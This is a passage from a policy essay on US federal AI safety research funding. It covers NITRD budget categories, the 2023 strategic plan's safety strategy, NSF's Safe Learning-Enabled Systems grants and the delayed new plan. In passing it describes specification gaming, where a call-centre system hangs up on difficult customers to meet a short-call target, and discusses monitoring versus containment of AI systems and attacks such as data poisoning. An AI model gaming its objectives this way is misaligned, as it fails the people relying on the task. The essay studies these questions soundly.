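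The notes on the 2025 request show safety work under both cybersecurity and Core AI. Homeland Security requested another $16 million under cybersecurity for a group of subjects that included "AI security and assurance" along with software assurance and data privacy. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, requested another $30 million under Core AI. It planned to start building computing facilities for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Counting only the cybersecurity column would miss the nuclear agency's project.

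GARD's funding is even harder to locate in the figures. The Council attributed a $32.8 million fall in DARPA's Core AI spending to the completion of GARD and four other programmes, and a $21.0 million fall in DARPA's data management spending to the completion of GARD and three of those four. But DARPA reported no AI Crosscut under data management, so if both explanations are right, some of GARD's funding was never counted in the AI total, even after DARPA joined the series.

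The 2023 figures therefore can't be used to work out a safety total. The published columns would look the same whether safety research made up 2 per cent or 20 per cent of the $3,121.9 million.

NITRD writes that its accounting "aligns AI R&D investments with the key strategies" of the 2019 plan. This is true only in the weak sense that most AI research fits under some strategy and a few areas, such as education and workforce, resemble one. The budget tables for 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 don't give spending by strategy. The 2020 supplement comes closest, listing programmes under headings that match the plan's eight strategies, but it gives no amounts. In the 2026 edition, the Council describes a focus area on security and resilience, which includes research to make AI systems easier to interpret and control, but gives no spending figure for it.

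### Criticism and the case for the present method

Much of the early criticism concerned the size of the total. *U.S. Looks to Boost Non-Military AI Research* (Radu, 2019) reported that experts thought the request, about $1 billion, was too little to keep the United States ahead of China. *Why we need to invest more in AI*, an opinion piece in The Hill, also called the request "not enough", and wrongly named IARPA among the agencies it covered. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank focused on US-China competition, later cited NITRD's totals in a paper on federal AI research and warned that China was increasing its public spending. An agency could answer all of these criticisms by spending more on AI capabilities without spending more on safety.

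There is a reasonable case for counting the money as NITRD does. Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, told Federal News Network that the first AI report was an "important mechanism" for seeing the government's AI research as a whole. The report does that fairly well. The main headings have stayed in place since 2020, so an agency can follow its own spending over several years. New headings would break the series and make more work for the two dozen agencies that already report spending in twelve areas for three years at a time.

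A better objection to counting by strategy is that many projects serve several strategies at once. The National Science and Technology Council made this point about its own list of programmes, where it put each programme under a single priority "for brevity". The National AI Research Institutes are listed under long-term investment, but their description also covers safety, explainability, agriculture, training for new researchers and access to computing. Any division of an institute's budget among these areas would be partly arbitrary.

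Agencies already make divisions of this kind, though, when they estimate the AI portion of a robotics or data project. NITRD also asks them how much of their communications research spending goes to advanced wireless networks, and it reports that amount separately without changing its main headings. In the 2026 request, advanced wireless accounted for $173.6 million of the $572.2 million for communications research. NITRD could similarly ask how much of the AI total goes to safety. A project could then count towards safety and still support other strategies, and the existing series would continue unbroken.

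A separate line for safety research in the tables would be hard to define. The 2016 plan showcased an engine-monitoring system under Strategy 4, and an agency that wanted to look diligent could report similar projects as safety research. NITRD would need examples as specific as the ones it wrote for AI, and a rule for projects that use AI to make something else safer. Without such a line, anyone compiling a safety total has to work from individual programmes and grants and make the same judgements about what counts.

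## The 2023 update, its results and its unfinished successor

OSTP began the next revision in February 2022 by asking the public for comments, and it received more than 60 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), most responses mentioned the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI (Strategy 3) or safety and security (Strategy 4). The Council counted the two subjects together, so its summary doesn't show how many respondents wanted more safety research.

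The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, argued in its *RFI Response* (2022) that harm from AI would become more frequent as more people used it, and more severe as they used it where the stakes were higher. The institute expected some safety methods to carry over to more advanced systems and others to need reworking. It therefore asked for a research programme that would anticipate advances in the technology and keep pace with them, but it didn't propose a budget or particular projects.

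The update contains proposals similar to some of these requests. Like the institute, the Council asked for safety methods that would scale with larger models and for research that would make it feasible to certify AI systems. Both documents use LEED, a voluntary certification scheme for buildings, as an example. But these ideas were common by 2023, and the Council didn't say which comments it had relied on. The two disagreed on international work. The institute wanted to include China in forums on AI, while the Council told agencies, in a new Strategy 9 on international collaboration, to weigh the risks of working with countries that might not share democratic values.

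### The rewritten Strategy 4

The Council published the update on 23 May 2023. It rewrote Strategy 4 in about two pages, whereas in 2019 it had kept the old text and added a box of new material above it.

The Council took its definitions of safety and security from a workshop report on trustworthy AI. Safety means limiting any new harm that a system causes, and security means checking that the system stays intact. For example, a delivery robot has a safety problem if it runs over someone's foot and a security problem if an intruder alters its maps. But the Council blurred this distinction by listing metrics for "goal alignment" among the open questions in security, so anyone who counted only the safety part of the strategy would miss some research on alignment.

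The Council's central question was how much testing is enough before deploying systems that nobody can fully explain, or non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Part of the difficulty is that rare failures take many trials to find. If a system fails at random once in every 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. For a failure that happens once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. The Council set no threshold and didn't suggest how an agency might choose one.

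Under "Building Safe AI", the Council asked for research that would reduce reliance on trial and error. Formal verification could give assurances of safety, and new programming languages and compilers could make AI more robust. The Council also wanted more researchers to have access to very large models, so that people outside the few groups able to build them could look for problems. It called the testing of "systems-of-systems" one of the most pressing challenges. A warehouse, for example, might use one AI system to steer its vehicles and another to schedule deliveries. The two could cause accidents together even if each had passed its own tests.

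"Securing AI" covers attacks already described in 2019, such as data poisoning and model inversion, and adds attacks on the supply chain. Developers rely on only a few tools, so an attacker who compromised one of them could reach many AI systems. The Council asked for research to support red-teaming and mathematical modelling of risks, and wanted AI security to become a field in its own right.

### Existential risk without a list of methods

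The 2023 update's paragraph on long-term risk starts with "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future, and artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In 2016 the Council played down long-term concerns about general AI and tied its safeguards to software that rewrites itself. In 2023 it wrote that the danger could arise through self-modifying AI "or other means", which is a more sensible scope.

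The Council named two more long-term risks. One is that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large, hard-to-predict social or environmental problems. The other is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task. For example, a call-centre program rewarded for short calls might learn to hang up on difficult customers. Treating this as a long-term risk is odd, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already presented it in 2016 as a problem for ordinary machine learning.

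The paragraph ends with the statement that these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", without specifying what kind. Strategy 4 no longer includes the four safeguards from 2016 (self-monitoring, confinement, value learning and values that provably survive self-modification), although parts of them appear elsewhere in the update.

Monitoring is the 2016 safeguard that the 2023 update best preserves. Under Strategy 6, the Council asked for standards to help "monitor and control emergent behaviors" and for better ways to audit systems in use. Most of this is oversight by people, whereas the 2016 safeguard was meant to be part of the system itself. Under Strategy 3, the Council supported "values-aligned" design, in which designers work out how to protect values such as privacy and fairness, a different problem from getting a system to infer what its users want. The Council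 didn't ask for formal verification of software that rewrites itself, though such verification might one day be possible.

The 2023 update has no real counterpart to confinement, only a remark that operators can restrict a system to conditions in which it performs well. The 2019 update had asked for methods of containing AI, but the matching list in the 2023 update replaces containment with monitoring. This matters because containment limits the damage a system can do, whereas monitoring can only reveal it. The Council gave no reason for the change.

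Some related subjects got more attention, so the update offers safety researchers more than the long-term paragraph suggests. Under Strategy 2, the Council asked for research on human oversight and control, and warned that a "human in the loop" doesn't always catch errors. Under Strategy 1, it called for theoretical work on what generative AI can and cannot do, and techniques to interpret its outputs. Although the Council officially recognised existential risk as a problem, it didn't indicate which projects on it to fund.

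### How the government judged its progress

MITRE had wanted specific outcomes that a committee could track. The Council met this aim only to a small extent in the update's closing chapter, which proposes seven main measures for evaluating agencies. Three are spending on AI research, spending on education, and the number of programmes that involve several agencies. Three more concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned service to give researchers computing power and data. The last is the number of federally supported testbeds.

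None of the seven measures tracks safety research. An agency could close all its safety projects and still improve its results by spending more on AI as a whole. The Council described the measures as an initial set that it might revise, and said some of the data would come from the budget supplement, which has no category for safety.

The National Science and Technology Council published the results in July 2024 in its *2020–2024 Progress Report*. One table has an X wherever an agency made "some level of effort" on a strategy. Eleven of the 21 agencies have an X for Strategy 4, compared with 18 for Strategy 1, which covers long-term investment in AI research. The table gives no amounts, so a large research programme counts the same as a small one.

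The projects listed under Strategy 4 are a mixture. Some fit it well:

- DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme demonstrated an AI system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. It made no false reports and missed nothing in eight test flights.
- The Defense Department developed a tool for testing whether image classifiers are robust enough for safety-critical decisions.
- NASA used formal verification on components of autonomous systems.

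Other entries under Strategy 4 fit it less well. DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme uses AI to detect doctored video, which does little to make AI itself safe. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported a request for comments on AI accountability policy, which drew 1,476 replies but was not a research programme. GARD, which the Council had credited to Strategy 4 in 2019, appears under Strategy 5, on shared data and testing environments. None of the entries under Strategy 4 concerns existential risk.

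The document covers a period beginning in 2020, and some of the work, such as TrojAI, was under way years before the 2023 update. The Council's description of the overall picture as "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update" therefore can't be true of everything in it. The Council gave clearer credit to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, with boxes throughout the document describing work that supported it, such as the risk assessments that nine agencies sent to the Department of Homeland Security.

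### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

If the plan influenced any safety programme, it was most likely NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, and Good Ventures, a foundation. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, is one with a machine learning component.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) explained in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, that tests on a fixed set of examples give only limited assurance about how a system will behave in conditions it has never encountered. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it. NSF was interested in both obvious failures, such as crashes, and "silent failures", such as a system being confident without good reason or competently achieving an objective nobody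 intended. It also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find problems that external testing would miss.

NSF ruled out research on defending systems against attackers, the subject of all three research programmes that the Council had credited to Strategy 4 in 2019. It also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy. This second rule prevents applicants from relabelling ordinary AI research as safety research, and the government's spending reports have no similar rule.

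NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, on about nine awards a year. At each of two deadlines, it would fund up to five projects of no more than $800,000 and up to four of no more than $1.5 million. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF managed the peer review and chose the winners. Its partners could observe the process and read the proposals, but their employees couldn't take part in any proposed project.

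The National Science Foundation announced the first 11 awards, totalling $10.9 million, in late October 2023 (*NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*). Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A Harvard project on the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI aims for mathematical assurance that systems will behave as intended. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. This resembles the self-monitoring in the 2016 plan, so NSF was funding a version of the idea in the same year that the Council dropped it from Strategy 4.

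The 2023 update can't have prompted the programme. NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023, twelve weeks before the update came out, and the first proposals were due three days after the update. The 2016 or 2019 version could have influenced the programme, but NSF didn't mention the plan when it described the programme's aims or announced the awards. NSF said the reason was that AI systems were growing quickly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings.

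The private money is a more visible influence, although NSF might have run a smaller programme without it. Michael Littman was on the update's writing team, and his NSF division, information and intelligent systems, was one of three that issued the call. The Council's writers may therefore have learned from NSF's programme through him, much as Jason Matheny could have brought IARPA's interests into the 2016 plan.

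### The case for and against the plan's influence

MITRE's complaint about the 2016 wording also applies to the 2023 update. The Council still gave no agency a safety budget or a result to achieve, so it is fair to call Strategy 4 a list of aspirations.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, welcomed the 2019 version in *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) as an update to the guidance that funding agencies would use to get high-impact results. This describes how the plan was supposed to work, but it was written too early to show that the plan had worked. By contrast, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another technology think tank, wrote in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". If so,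 a safety programme may match the plan because both reflect those priorities, rather than because the plan led to the programme.

The budget process offers some support for ITIF's view. OMB and OSTP gave agencies the instruction that bore directly on budgets before the 2023 update, in a joint memorandum for fiscal year 2024 that the Council cited in the update. They told agencies to prioritise trustworthy AI in general, among other technologies.

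The argument from coordination is more convincing. NITRD's AI working group followed from a recommendation in the 2016 plan and gives programme managers a regular place to compare their work. The progress report also has examples of cooperation on Strategy 4. NIST runs TrojAI's public challenge for IARPA, and NSF and the Department of Energy set up a joint network for privacy research. Agencies could have arranged such projects without a national plan, but regular contact probably made them easier to arrange.

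The plan may also have made safety a more respectable subject. In 2023, a programme manager arguing with a sceptical colleague could cite a White House document that named existential risk. This effect is hard to test, because people rarely record why they found a proposal respectable. A grant competition probably does more for a field's standing, since it gives researchers money to work on the subject. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said its awards sent "a clear message to the AI research community" when the agency announced them.

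The most direct federal response to the problems in "Building Safe AI" was, however, a minor part of the AI budget. The first awards, worth $10.9 million, equal about 2 per cent of what NSF spent on Core AI in 2023, and about a third of 1 per cent of the government's total spending on AI research. These percentages are rough, because the awards run for several years and include private money. They also exclude every other safety project, so they aren't enough to judge whether the government spent too little on safety overall.

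### Waiting for a new plan

The second Trump administration decided to replace the 2023 update. On 29 April 2025 NITRD's coordination office, acting for OSTP, asked the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan. NITRD lists the request under its Federal Register citation, *90 FR 17835* (2025). The rewrite was meant to speed up innovation, strengthen economic and national security, promote human flourishing and maintain American dominance in AI over the next three to five years. Safety was not a separate aim, though some safety research could qualify under national security.

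The office received 333 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, and also planned to consider the 10,068 responses to an earlier request about an AI Action Plan. ITIF wanted "unlocking AI" to be the guiding goal of federal research. It also recommended research on how a system's technical design affects its performance. Such research could improve safety by showing which designs fail less often, but ITIF mainly wanted to make AI useful to Americans.

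America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, recommended that OSTP publish a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan. It also proposed DARPA-led work on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA later cited as a basis for AI Forge. Safety research thus kept a place in federal policy while the strategic plan was being rewritten, and this time the White House had named an agency to lead it.

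It was not a leading theme, though. When the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) prepared a hearing on the Action Plan in January 2026, it wanted to know how OSTP was coordinating the agencies' work. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Michael Kratsios, by then OSTP's director, summed up the priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

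OMB and OSTP put AI and quantum computing at the top of their research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The administration's later budget request promised to maintain AI research funding at key agencies. Like the 2019 executive order, both are broad and neither guarantees anything for safety research.

The Wilson Center checked the Action Plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence on 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly implemented and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. The progress most relevant to safety was at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute), which had published evaluations of several Chinese models. The Wilson Center found that agencies had done best on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document. A new research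 plan would be such a document, but OSTP had apparently not produced one.

In late June 2026, the 2023 update was still the newest version on NITRD's list of AI publications. On 20 August, Stan (2026) reported in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* that OSTP still owed an AI plan. This was probably the research plan, because the Action Plan had assigned it to OSTP a year earlier. The article was about the National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which lists AI and autonomy among 15 critical technology areas but does not replace the research plan.

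No successor appears to have been announced as of early December 2026. The delay is not yet unusual, since almost four years passed between the 2019 and 2023 versions. The law still requires the government to renew the plan. The 2023 version remains the most recent official list of federal priorities for AI safety research, though the administration has said it intends to rewrite it.
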